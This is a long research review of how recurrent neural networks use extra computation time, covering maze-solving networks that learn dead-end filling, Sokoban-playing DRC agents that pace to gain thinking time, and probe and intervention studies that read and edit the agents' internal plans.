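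A 9×9 maze is a picture of a 5×5 grid of junctions and the passages between them, as Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. It has 25 junctions, compared with 900 in a 59×59 maze and 10,201 in a 201×201 maze. Bansal and colleagues' network solved 74 of 100 201×201 mazes in 2,000 ticks, and 20 of its 26 failures had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464. Bansal and colleagues also show a solved 801×801 maze. Their text gives 20,000 ticks for it and a caption gives 10,000, but both give a depth of 100,004 layers, which fits the higher figure.

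To see what the network was relying on, Bansal and colleagues let it work on one maze for 50 ticks and then replaced its hidden state with the state from another maze. Networks with recall still solved the maze in the input 97% to 100% of the time, while networks without recall never did. Networks with recall also recovered when the experimenters set the whole state to zero or moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start. These networks use the maze to correct their hidden state at each tick.

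The remedies don't make training reliable in every case, and several later papers try to fix this. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) reports that many training runs fail when the hidden state is small, because nothing controls how much the state grows or shrinks from tick to tick. It therefore limits how far apart one tick can push two similar states. Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, still describe unstable performance on hard inputs as a common problem. They report steadier results on mazes, chess and Sudoku when training aims at slightly blurred copies of the correct answer and a second network scores the outputs.

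### Filling in dead ends

The repeated step can be quite simple. One network of Bansal and colleagues' design, trained on 9×9 mazes and run on a 33×33 maze, appears to solve it by dead-end filling, a standard maze-solving method. Over 40 ticks, its output first marks the closed ends of passages as off the path. The marking then spreads back along each passage and stops at a junction until only one way on is left.

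In the small maze below, letters are open squares, dots are walls, and the path must lead from S to G.

```
.  H  .  .  .
S  A  B  C  G
.  .  D  .  .
.  F  E  J  K
```

The rule blocks every open square that has only one open neighbour, except S and G. It applies to all squares at the same time.

| Tick | Squares blocked | Squares still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H, F, K | S, A, B, C, G, D, E, J |
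| 2 | J | S, A, B, C, G, D, E |
| 3 | E | S, A, B, C, G, D |
| 4 | D | S, A, B, C, G |

The fifth tick changes nothing, because every remaining square except S and G has two open neighbours. If the network had to answer after two ticks, D and E would still be in the answer, and two more ticks would remove them. The same rule solves a maze of any size if it has no loops and the network has enough ticks. The number of ticks needed depends on the deepest side passage, so a long path with short side passages can take fewer ticks than a short path with a deep one.

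The rule removes squares that cannot be on any route from S to G. It never generates routes and compares their scores, so it is not search as Taufeeque and colleagues define it. A maze without loops has only one route from S to G, which leaves nothing to compare. The rule also has no measure of which route is better, so it could not choose between two that remained. This is true even if the open squares are taken to represent all the routes not yet excluded, and narrowing that set is counted as a kind of search.

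Dead-end filling is a weak example of implicit planning. It fits the broader idea because the network improves a path in its hidden state and nobody programmed the rule. But the training labels were complete paths, whereas an agent rewarded only for reaching the exit has to form a plan without ever seeing one.

Elimination can also look like search to someone who sees only the network's outputs. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a maze where, by the fourth tick, the output contains two routes from one endpoint, and one of them later fades. The network could be comparing two plans, or it could still be filling in a long dead end. In the small maze, for example, two passages still lead on from B after the second tick, and only one does after the fourth.

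### Changing more than the size of the maze

Elimination was enough to solve the mazes in these experiments because none had loops and the start always had exactly one exit. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Knutson and colleagues varied both features to see whether the networks had learned a general method. They tested Bansal and colleagues' maze network and one that Anil and colleagues had trained, in a 2022 paper, to reach a state that further ticks would not change.

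The earlier results held up on larger mazes of the familiar kind. With 3,000 ticks, Bansal and colleagues' network solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99. The other network did less well on mazes larger than 59×59, and increasing its ticks from 1,000 to 3,000 did not change its accuracy.

Loops caused a sharp drop in accuracy, and running for more than 30 ticks didn't help, as expected if the network fills dead ends. Opening the wall between G and K in the small maze joins the squares B, C, G, K, J, E and D in a loop. Each of them now has at least two open neighbours, so the rule blocks only H and F and then stops. The output contains both the direct two-move route from B to G and the six-move detour. More ticks can't remove the detour, because no square in it ever becomes a dead end.

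To check how closely the network matches dead-end filling, Knutson and colleagues ran the algorithm on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The network's output was identical to the algorithm's 98.8% of the time, including on mazes where both were wrong. The shared errors are more informative than the shared correct answers, which any correct method would also produce.

The network stopped matching dead-end filling when the start had more than one exit. Dead-end filling still solves such mazes if they have no loops, but the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and the other network's fell to 94%. Accuracy fell as the number of exits rose, and the failure rate stayed about the same in larger mazes. Some wrong answers missed the path by a pixel or two, and others left out large parts of it. The network must therefore have learned something close to dead-end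 filling that also relies on how training mazes begin.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that this is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but applies them to the wrong goal. In the training mazes, removing dead ends and finding the shortest path always give the same answer, so the network could do equally well by learning either. The agent that learns to seek red things instead of doors was trained with the same ambiguity. Unlike that agent, the maze network seems to have no goal that it represents and searches for, only a rule that stops short of the right answer.

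Adding mazes with loops to the training set, even in small amounts, removed the simple rule's worst failure. Accuracy across the test mazes jumped when the chance of opening each wall in training rose from 0 to 1%. But the retrained networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues could not identify any algorithm that matched the networks' behaviour.

Bansal and colleagues had concluded that their networks settle into a fixed hidden state. Knutson and colleagues examined the state after 3,000 ticks and found that the maze network usually alternates between two states instead, as it did in all 100 mazes of size 39×39. The answers were still correct because both states translate into the same path. A rule that stops the network once its state stops changing would therefore never take effect, even though the network had finished the maze.

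In their first preprint, from October 2024, Knutson and colleagues concluded that extrapolation was "less robust than previously suggested". They noted that the leftover loops resembled dead-end filling, but they had not yet measured the agreement or retrained the networks. In the published version, from 2026, they answer "partially" to whether the networks had learned an algorithm. Both versions report the same failures, but the later tests show that many of them follow from the same rule that explains the success on large mazes. This makes the success easier to understand but weaker evidence of reasoning.

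### Learned stopping on harder pictures

In the experiments so far, people chose how long the networks ran on harder problems. *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* instead adds the halting unit from Adaptive Computation Time to recurrent vision networks. In one task, PathFinder, each image contains two discs among dashed curves, and the network must determine whether the same curve connects them. The networks trained on curves of 9, 14 and 18 segments and were tested on curves of 21 and 24. For the maze task, they trained on 9×9 and 15×15 mazes and were tested on 19×19 and 25×25 mazes.

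The best design, LocRNN, which has two interacting groups of units, scored 92.9% on curves of 21 segments and 85.8% on curves of 24, where guessing gives 50%. It solved 86.8% of the 19×19 mazes and 50.0% of the 25×25 ones. It also ran for longer on harder inputs. Curves of 9 segments typically took four to six ticks and curves of 24 took up to nine, and in mazes the number of ticks rose with the length of the solution. Training on PathFinder allowed up to 12 ticks, so the results on longer curves show that the halting unit adjusts to new inputs, but not that the network can run past its training limit.

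These results don't isolate the benefit of learned stopping. The paper reports that learned halting beat a rule that stops when the hidden state settles, but the two methods ran on different kinds of network. A plain residual network with shared weights and the same halting unit solved no mazes, so the design of the loop mattered a great deal. Bansal and colleagues' networks, which have no halting unit, solved 97% of 59×59 mazes after training only on 9×9 ones. The two studies differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but a network evidently doesn't need to learn when to stop to benefit from running longer. If it keeps a correct answer once it has one, the experimenter can let it run for a long time, although this wastes computation on easy inputs.

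### What the extra ticks establish

The clearest result is that gradient descent can find weights that support a long serial computation, which the Turing machine proof doesn't show. With recall, each tick applies five convolutions, so information moves at most five positions along a bit string per tick. In a 512-bit string, the first bit can't affect the last output until about tick 100. No network of this design could solve strings this long within the 30-tick training deadline, whatever its weights, yet trained networks solved 97% of them when they ran for longer.

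It also shows that a fixed deadline in training doesn't necessarily prevent a network from learning such a computation. The networks with recall and fixed timing extrapolated well, and random timing mainly made them faster or more reliable. But both tasks reward partial progress. In mazes, each dead end the network fills makes its predicted path more accurate. In prefix sums, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the network settled the earlier bits first, so each tick could make more of the output correct. These experiments don't test whether a network could learn a search whose intermediate results don't improve the output.

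Chess comes closest to needing that kind of search, because a good player has to compare moves by the opponent's possible replies. Extra ticks also helped least in chess. The remedies raised peak accuracy by only about four percentage points, and Bansal and colleagues found an apparent ceiling on much harder puzzles. In one example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, the output at tick 15 gave weight to several rook moves and a queen move, and later ticks narrowed these to one move. The outputs alone don't show whether the network was comparing the moves by their consequences or slowly recognising a familiar pattern.

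Mazes with loops could test whether a network searches. A network that searches should represent both routes around a loop and some measure of their lengths, and changing that measure should change which route it marks. The retrained networks of Knutson and colleagues are good candidates for this test because they solve many mazes that dead-end filling cannot solve, and nobody yet knows how they do it.

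## How game-playing agents use extra time

Unlike the maze networks, which learned from pictures of finished solutions, a game-playing agent learns only from reward. If it plans, it does so because planning brought more reward than its other behaviors did. Its hidden state also persists from one move to the next, so it can get more time by continuing a computation over several moves. Most of the evidence comes from one recurrent network design trained on the puzzle game Sokoban.

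### A puzzle with moves that cannot be undone

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and a box against a long wall can only slide along it. Filling the nearest target first may also block the only corridor to another one. The player is rewarded immediately for filling that target and may discover the problem twenty moves later, when it is too late to solve the level.

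Guez and colleagues used levels with four boxes on a 10×10 grid whose outer ring is wall. Their agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, earns 10 for finishing the level, and receives a small penalty at every step. A level ends after 120 steps.

The levels were sorted by difficulty according to which earlier agents failed to solve them. The medium set contains levels that a small agent failed to solve in ten attempts. This agent solved about 95% of ordinary levels, but its hidden state was reset after every move, so it could not carry a plan forward. The levels it failed are therefore a favourable place to look for benefits from longer computation. The hard set contains 3,332 levels that a larger agent with its memory intact also failed to solve.

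### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

The network that Guez and colleagues designed, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is built from LSTMs whose hidden state is laid out like the level. Each square of the grid has its own 32 numbers in each layer, and 3×3 convolutions update them. A network called DRC($D$, $N$) has $D$ layers with separate weights and runs them for $N$ ticks before each move. At tick $n$, layer $d$ computes

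$$(c_d^n, h_d^n) = \text{ConvLSTM}_d\left(i_t,\; c_d^{n-1},\; h_d^{n-1},\; h_{d-1}^n\right)$$

Here $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the level, $c$ is the layer's memory cell and $h$ is its output. Each layer combines the picture, its own previous state and the latest output of the layer below. The bottom layer instead receives the top layer's output from the previous tick. Every layer also receives averages and maxima taken over the whole grid, which carry simple signals across the level in one tick.

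After the last tick, a small feedforward part takes the whole grid as input and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. In DRC(3,3), the version that worked best across tasks, the hidden state contains 3 × 2 × 10 × 10 × 32 = 19,200 numbers.

Training changes the weights in the direction

$$(g_t - v_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t)$$

where $\pi(a_t)$ is the probability the network gave to the move it made, $v_t$ is its estimate of future reward and $g_t$ is the reward that actually followed, partly estimated. A move that turns out better than expected becomes more likely. Nothing in this rule mentions plans, and the network has no built-in simulator of the game. The backward pass does cover 20 environment steps, or 60 ticks in DRC(3,3), so training can adjust what the network computes on one move to improve another move up to 19 steps later.

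After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of ordinary levels it had never seen. Three networks structured like planners did worse. I2A, which predicts future frames with a learned model, solved 84%, ATreeC, which is built like a search tree, solved 57%, and a value iteration network solved 56%. The comparison is uneven because the value iteration network had about 63,000 weights and DRC(3,3) had over a million. On a plain navigation task, which suits value iteration well, the smaller network led DRC(3,3) by 80% to 30% after a million steps and trailed it by 97% to 99% after ten million.

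An LSTM with three layers and three ticks but no grid layout solved only 74% of the Sokoban levels, so being able to loop was not enough to perform well. The grid lets the network apply the same local rule at every position, as the maze networks did.

### Layers against ticks

Guez and colleagues compared three ways of arranging nine layer updates per move. DRC(3,3) runs three layers three times each, DRC(9,1) runs nine different layers once each, and DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times.

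DRC(9,1), which has nine separate layers, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but reached a similar score on ordinary levels. When both were trained on medium levels, DRC(9,1) scored 94% and DRC(3,3) scored 91.5%. DRC(1,9), which repeats one layer nine times, was less effective, though it has no more weights than DRC(1,1), the smallest version. Repeating a layer therefore saves weights, but within a single move it has no clear advantage over the same depth in separate layers. The comparison doesn't test whether the agent needs a loop, because every version carries its hidden state from move to move.

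The larger network also did better on unfamiliar levels. Trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) scored 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, while DRC(1,1) scored 33.5 points lower. Both had trained only on levels with four boxes. With seven boxes on the same size of grid, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 points and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5. A table of memorised positions could not do this, because there are far too many possible arrangements. But DRC(3,3) has about 300,000 more weights as well as three times the computation per move, so the difference can't be attributed to the extra ticks alone.

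### Thinking steps

Guez and colleagues then gave trained agents extra time at the start of a level by making them do nothing for up to ten steps while their hidden state kept updating on the same picture. DRC networks solved about 5% more of the medium levels. An LSTM without the grid layout did not improve.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the experiment with a DRC(3,3) that they trained for two billion steps and released publicly. Their paper is the first version of the one by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues whose definition of search is used above. The agent solved 76.6% of 50,000 medium levels with no thinking steps and 81.3% with six. Six thinking steps add 18 ticks to the three that the agent normally gets before its first move.

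The first version of the work reports improvement only up to six steps, and FAR AI's July 2024 summary reports success levelling off or declining slightly after that. But the current version places the slight drop beyond sixteen steps. In all of them, most of the benefit comes early.

The average conceals changes in both directions.

| Result with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of levels |
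|---|---|
| Failed before, now solved | 6.87% |
| Solved before, now failed | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher return | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower return | 5.26% |
| Failed both times | 16.50% |

With extra time to think, the agent solved 29% of the levels it had been failing and failed 3% of those it had been solving. It also solved nearly a fifth of all levels faster. The new failures resemble overthinking in the maze networks, although here a later tick may replace one workable plan with another workable plan that the agent then carries out badly.

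On levels the agent solved only with thinking steps, it took longer to place each of the first three boxes and less time to place the fourth. In one such level, the agent without thinking steps pushed a box one square to the right and then went back for another, but the first push had made a third box impossible to place. After six thinking steps, it started with a different box and solved the level. Extra time evidently helps the agent avoid pushes that look promising but make the level unsolvable.

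Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured the benefit of thinking steps during training by subtracting the success rate without them from the rate with eight. The benefit was already strong after 70 million training steps, about 3.5% of the full run. It then slowly weakened on medium levels but not on hard ones. One possible reason is that the agent learned rules of thumb good enough to solve many medium levels immediately. Another is that it learned to take extra time when needed, without an experimenter forcing it to.

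### Pacing

The trained agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches any box. In one level, it went down, up, down, up and down before solving the puzzle. When given six thinking steps before moving, it walked straight to the first box and then made the same pushes. The extra moves had reduced its reward and left the board unchanged, but each one had given the network three more ticks of computation.

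Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested whether the agent paces in cycles to gain time to think. They found that most cycles start within the first five steps of a level, when most of the irreversible choices are still ahead. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of these early cycles. They also replaced cycles of $N$ steps with $N$ thinking steps, intervening just before the cycle was due to begin. In at least 60% of levels, the agent's next 30 or more steps then matched those it would have taken after the cycle. Thirty steps is the median length of a whole solution in the ordinary training levels. In 82% of cases, no new cycle started in the $N$ steps after the thinking ended.

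These results show that extra thinking time can replace the cycles, but they don't quite show that the agent walks in circles to gain time. It might trace a cycle by accident because its plan is still changing, so that it heads for one box, switches to another and turns back. The plan would settle during the cycle, and forced thinking would remove this kind of cycle just as well.

A retraining experiment in the later version of the paper separates these explanations better. The original agent can only move up, down, left or right. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained new agents that could also do nothing, for a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1, while the penalty for a move stayed at 0.1. An agent that cycles to gain time should stand still instead when the penalty for that is lower, whereas an agent that cycles because it switches between boxes by accident has no reason to. The new agents did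 stand still, and they did so more often when the penalty was smaller. The total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. Some cycles remained, and these may be accidental.

The agents' success rate fell from 70% to 60% across these settings. The paper describes performance as staying similar, but the ten-point drop is twice the gain from six thinking steps. The drop may have occurred because an agent that has ruined a level can wait until time runs out at half the usual penalty, so training gives it less incentive to avoid ruining levels. With three training runs per setting, the drop could also be partly noise. The experiment supports the claim that agents choose to spend time, but it does not show that lowering the penalty for waiting makes them better at the game.

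The smallest network, DRC(1,1), also paces, although it has only one tick per move. Forcing it to take thinking steps removes about 60% of its early cycles and lets it solve more levels. Pacing therefore doesn't require several ticks per move, provided that the hidden state carries over between moves. The plan measured inside the network also improves faster during cycles than at other times.

### When pacing pays

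Six steps of pacing incur 0.6 in penalties. Finishing a level earns 10, so if nothing else mattered, pacing would have to raise the chance of success by six percentage points to offset the penalties. But an agent that fails to finish keeps losing 0.1 per step until time runs out, which makes success worth more than 10.

Suppose a solution takes 30 steps, or 36 with pacing, and the time limit is 105 steps, the average in the training runs of Garriga-Alonso and colleagues. The agent loses 3.6 in penalties if it paces and solves the level, and 10.5 if it fails, a difference of 6.9. If it fails, it also leaves at least one box off its target, which loses another 1. Solving the level instead of failing is therefore worth 10 + 6.9 + 1 = 17.9.

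On a level that the agent would fail anyway, pacing costs nothing extra, because the penalties run to the time limit regardless. The agent pays the 0.6 only on levels that it would have solved without pacing. If $q$ is its chance of success without pacing, the increase $\Delta$ that it needs is

$$\Delta = \frac{0.6\, q}{17.9}$$

For medium levels, with $q = 0.766$, this gives 2.6 percentage points. The measured benefit of six thinking steps was 4.7 points, so pacing would be worthwhile even if the agent paced on every medium level.

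Discounting changes this considerably. Training used a discount factor of 0.97 per step, so a reward 30 steps away counts for 40% of its value and one 36 steps away for 33%. Delaying the final reward by six steps therefore loses more than the penalties do. The table shows the calculation with discounting, and also with the penalty of 0.01 per step that Guez and colleagues list in their appendix. It leaves out the first three boxes, although pacing would delay their rewards too.

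| Penalty per step | Discount factor | Cost of pacing on a level solved anyway | Value of turning failure into success | Increase needed on medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 0.60 | 17.9 | 2.6 points |
| 0.01 | none | 0.06 | 11.7 | 0.4 points |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 4.7 | 15.8 points |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 15.4 points |

Pacing for six steps on every medium level would reduce the agent's reward under the objective actually used in training. Doing so on ordinary levels would be even worse, since the agent already solves 99.3% of them and has almost nothing to gain. Pacing can increase reward only if the agent does it selectively, on levels where it is likely to make a push that leaves the level unsolvable. The agent does seem to be selective, since Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles on the medium levels, or about one for every four levels if they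 ran all 50,000.

Training therefore produced something like a halting decision without a dedicated halting unit, as the agent chose between a useful move and a harmless one. Each extra tick reduced the agent's return through the game's penalties and the discount on future rewards.

### An agent with a built-in option to imagine

Pacing is an inefficient way to get more time to compute, because every pause takes as long as a real move. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) gave a recurrent agent a quicker option and compared how it and 94 people used their time.

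The task is a 4×4 maze whose edges wrap around, so a player who leaves on one side enters on the opposite side. Each episode lasts 20 seconds and has new walls and a hidden goal. Whenever the player reaches the goal, the game moves them to a random square. They try to reach the goal as many times as possible before time runs out.

The agent is a GRU network with 100 units. At each update it can move, which takes 400 milliseconds of game time, or perform a rollout, which takes 120 milliseconds. In a rollout, the agent samples up to eight imagined moves from its current policy and uses a learned model of the maze to predict where they lead. The rollout ends early if it reaches the goal. The network then receives the imagined moves as an extra input, along with a signal for whether they reached the goal. A rollout takes as long as 0.3 moves, so it is worthwhile if it shortens the route by more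 than 0.3 moves on average.

After training, the agent chose to imagine on about 30% of its updates, without having been told when to do so. It imagined mostly at the start of a trial and far from the goal, where people also took longer to respond. Jensen and colleagues estimated each person's thinking time by subtracting from their response time the delay they showed when the game displayed the best path. When the agent was put in the same positions as the participants, its probability of imagining correlated with their thinking time at 0.186. This relation is weak for single decisions, accounting for only about 3.5% of the variation. Distance to the goal alone correlated more strongly with thinking time, at 0.272. Once Jensen and colleagues took distance into account, the agent's correlation fell to 0.070, so its imagining adds little to predictions of individual pauses.

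In tests on the agent itself, forcing it to perform more rollouts before it set off reduced the number of moves it needed, up to at least 15 rollouts. When Jensen and colleagues let the agent run the same number of rollouts but blocked their results, the benefit was much smaller, so the content of the rollouts mattered more than the extra updates. The agent became more likely to take a rollout's first move if that rollout reached the goal, and less likely if it missed.

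Jensen and colleagues also kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled when they happened, and the agent collected less reward. Most experiments with learned stopping lacked this kind of comparison, which changes only the timing of computation and not the amount. The comparison is imperfect because the agent had trained only with its own timing. An agent trained on a fixed schedule might have learned to make better use of it.

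When it runs several rollouts in a row, this agent generates possible plans, checks whether they succeed and shifts toward those that do, which comes close to search. But its designers supplied the routine that simulates a sequence of moves and returns the result. The agent learned the model of the maze, when to use the routine and how to respond to its results. This shows that a recurrent network can learn to control a search routine it is given, even when using it takes up time. Whether a network will build such a routine itself is a harder question, and it is the reason for the interest in Sokoban agents.

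### More ticks on 31 tasks

Results from two small grid games might not carry over to other tasks. The 2026 study by Ghugare and colleagues covers 31 tasks, of which 25 come from OGBench, a collection where agents learn from recorded data to move objects, solve puzzles and navigate. The others are the box-moving game and Lights Out. Their network is simpler than the DRC and doesn't need a view of a whole grid. At tick $i$ it updates its state $c_i$ by

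$$c_{i+1} = f_i \odot c_i + (1 - f_i) \odot I_i$$

where $f_i$ is a gate between 0 and 1, $I_i$ is a proposed new value, and $\odot$ means that the network multiplies the numbers one by one. This is the same weighted average as in a GRU. The state starts at zero for every move, so the agent can't continue an earlier computation and has nothing to gain by pacing. Its deadline really is fixed.

Performance generally rose with more ticks. In OGBench, the improvement was large for moving objects and solving puzzles but marginal for navigation. With five ticks, the recurrent network solved 97% of the hardest box-moving tasks and 72% of 4×5 Lights Out puzzles. A small feedforward network with about as many weights solved 37% and 0.5%, respectively. A deep feedforward network with roughly five times as many weights solved 58% and 0.2%, so depth without weight sharing was not enough to match the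 recurrent network.

When Ghugare and colleagues replaced their gated update with a plain residual block, repeated the same number of times, most of the benefit disappeared. An LSTM did slightly better than their own design. Guez and colleagues had also found that a DRC without gates was unstable. Agents seem to need a way to protect what they have already computed to benefit from more ticks.

Ghugare and colleagues prove their theorem about time limits by constructing a problem that faster policies can't fully solve. Each state contains the code of a program followed by padding, and the agent must answer yes or no. The right answer is the opposite of the program's answer for that state. A policy with enough time can run the program and reverse its answer. But a faster policy is itself one of the programs, so it gives the wrong answer in states that contain its own code.

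A second theorem extends this to longer tasks. Each correct answer now removes one symbol of padding, a wrong answer ends the episode, and the agent is rewarded only when no padding is left. Training covers a limited number of short tasks, so a fast policy can store all their answers and score perfectly. On infinitely many longer tasks, it eventually encounters its own code and fails. A perfect training score therefore can't show that an agent has enough time to compute the general solution. Both proofs depend on states designed to contradict the policy.

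Ghugare and colleagues tested this idea in practice by training agents on short tasks and evaluating them on longer ones. Agents with five ticks usually did better than the feedforward networks. This result fits the theorem, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a reused rule transfers more easily to longer tasks than a set of separate layers does.

### Why behaviour cannot settle whether an agent searches

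Guez and colleagues tested for planning by checking whether an agent could handle new situations, learn from little data and improve with more time. DRC networks meet all three conditions. These results rule out some simple accounts. For example, a network that only looked up moves in a table in a single tick would gain nothing from processing the same picture again. But at least two kinds of procedure remain possible, and they would behave in much the same way.

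In Sokoban, a network that searches might work out the results of pushing the boxes in several different orders and keep the best, like the route-comparing network in the maze. Another, like the route-correcting network, might hold a single plan that starts with each box matched to the nearest target. It would repair this plan as signals spread a few squares per tick and reveal pushes that would cut off another target. Both networks would improve with time, give up greedy pushes and benefit from pacing.

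Garriga-Alonso and colleagues solved the levels with A*, a standard search algorithm, and compared two measures with the number of thinking steps the agent needed. Levels with longer shortest solutions took more thinking steps, but the number of positions A* had to examine was only weakly related. This may be a clue to what the agent is doing, because the time a spreading signal takes would depend on the solution's length, while the time a search takes should depend on how many alternatives it has to consider. However, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out that the network may use different rules of thumb from their version of A*, in which case different levels would be hard for it.

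The early plateau, too, is consistent with either a repair rule or a search. Thinking steps stop helping after a few dozen ticks, whereas conventional search can keep improving for as long as it runs. Guez and colleagues report that a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of hard levels in ten hours, while DRC(9,1) playing alone solved 80% in less than 48 minutes. A repair rule would stop when it had no more conflicts to fix, but a search would also stop improving if the hidden state could hold only a few candidates or if training had never rewarded it for running longer.

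More behavioural tests could narrow the possibilities, for instance by using levels with many tempting alternatives but short solutions. Such tests would still only measure how long the procedure takes and where it fails, and a sufficiently elaborate rule of thumb can match a search in both.

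## What has been found inside the Sokoban network

Researchers have studied what the Sokoban agent computes by looking for its plans in the hidden state and then tracing the weights that build them. Most of the evidence comes from two trained DRC(3,3) networks, which have three layers and run three ticks per move. Taufeeque and colleagues examined one they had trained for two billion steps. Bush, Chung and colleagues examined another, trained for 250 million steps, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The networks are separate, but the two teams share a member. Both teams could read the agent's future moves from the hidden state and change those moves by editing that state. They disagree about whether the procedure that produces the moves is a search.

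### Reading a route from the hidden state

Both teams used linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in some part of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Bush and colleagues trained probes to answer a question about each square of the level: when a box next leaves this square, which way will the agent push it? There are five possible answers (up, down, left, right, and never), and the score for answer $k$ is

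$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that one layer's memory cell holds for that square. The probe gives the answer with the highest score. It has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, so it can do little more than read off what is already there. The researchers ran the agent on 3,000 levels, recorded what it did, and fitted the weights to those records. Since the right answer depends on what the agent does later, a probe that gets it right from the current state has found information about the future.

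Some future moves are obvious from the level, so Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the picture alone. They scored each probe by F1, which is high only if most of the predicted pushes happen and most of the pushes that happen were predicted. In his summary of the work, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush reports F1 scores above 0.86 for box pushes when the probe reads the hidden state, and 0.25 when it reads the picture. For the direction from which the agent will step onto each square, the scores were above 0.8 from the hidden state and 0.2 from the picture. Also giving the probe the eight neighbouring squares barely improved its predictions, so the network keeps its information about a square at that square's position in the hidden state.

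Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar probe on all three layers at once and tested it on the hard levels, where greedy play fails. Its F1 score for box directions was 86.4 out of 100. It also predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, a longer span than most solutions to the ordinary levels. These figures exclude the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

### Why prediction is not enough

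A probe may detect something that only correlates with the plan, so both teams also edited the hidden state to change the probe's output and checked whether the agent's moves changed to match.

Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest edit that raises a chosen score to a target level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\, \max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here $h$ is the part of the hidden state that the probe reads, and $p$ is the probe's list of weights for the chosen direction. Suppose $h$ has only two numbers, $(1, 1)$, and $p$ is $(3, 4)$. The score is 3 + 4 = 7. To raise it to 30, the formula adds 23/25 of $p$ to $h$. The new $h$ is $(3.76, 4.68)$, and its score is 11.28 + 18.72 = 30. The intervention also sets the scores for the other directions to zero. A target score that is too low may leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, and one that is too high can make it act at random.

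For each box move, the researchers tried all three of the other directions. The average causal effect, the share of these attempts in which the box moved in the intended direction, was 49.3%. Many failures involved directions that would have made the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall from which it could not return. The researchers therefore also report a best-case effect of 82.5%, which counts a move as a success if at least one of the three edits worked without obviously trapping the box.

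The best-case figure is higher partly because three attempts will succeed more often than one, whatever causes the failures. If each edit worked independently 49.3% of the time, at least one of the three would work in 87% of cases, so the rise to 82.5% doesn't show that the network was rejecting bad moves. Taufeeque and colleagues mention another possible reason for the failures, which is that they edited only the square where the box stood, so the rest of the old route was still in the hidden state and contradicted the edit. When they stopped editing, the agent usually went back to a better plan.

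Other probes also predicted the agent's behavior well, but editing the hidden state with them rarely worked. The probe for which box the agent would push next had an F1 of 74.2, but edits with it succeeded only 5.5% of the time on average. The probe for the agent's own steps had an F1 of 72.3, and edits with it succeeded 7.1% of the time. The plan that drives the agent therefore seems to consist mainly of routes for the boxes.

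Bush and colleagues edited whole routes instead of single moves. They built levels with a short and a long route for the same task, so that the agent would normally choose the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of a similar size.

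| Layer edited | Agent takes the long walk: probe / random | Box takes the long route: probe / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

Edits using the probe's weights did better than random edits in every layer, though the random edits worked surprisingly often and their success varied widely from one set of weights to another. The 200 levels of each type are rotated and reflected versions of 25 designs, all simpler than ordinary Sokoban levels.

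The two teams' results for the agent's own steps seem to conflict, since edits to these were the most successful in Bush and colleagues' experiment and among the least successful in Taufeeque and colleagues'. A later study of Taufeeque and colleagues' network found that the numbers representing the agent's steps matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which could explain the difference. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the edited part of the route involved no pushing, while Taufeeque and colleagues tested steps of all kinds.

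### How the plan grows

The teams used probes to read the plan at every tick, and found that it improved within a single environment step as well as from one step to the next. Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded the plan after each tick. The plan's F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their network, where the routes also became longer.

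F1 measures how closely the plan matches what the agent later does, not how good the plan is. If the network quickly formed a plan containing a disastrous push and the agent then made that push, the score would still be high. The evidence that plans improve comes from levels that the agent solves only with thinking steps. Bush and colleagues also tested the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million, and found that it began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once probes could decode its plans well.

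The probes also add to the behavioural evidence on pacing. On the hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues compared each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in a random level where the agent was not pacing.

| Measure | In a cycle | Not in a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the plan at the start | 51.1 | 68.1 |
| Rise in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

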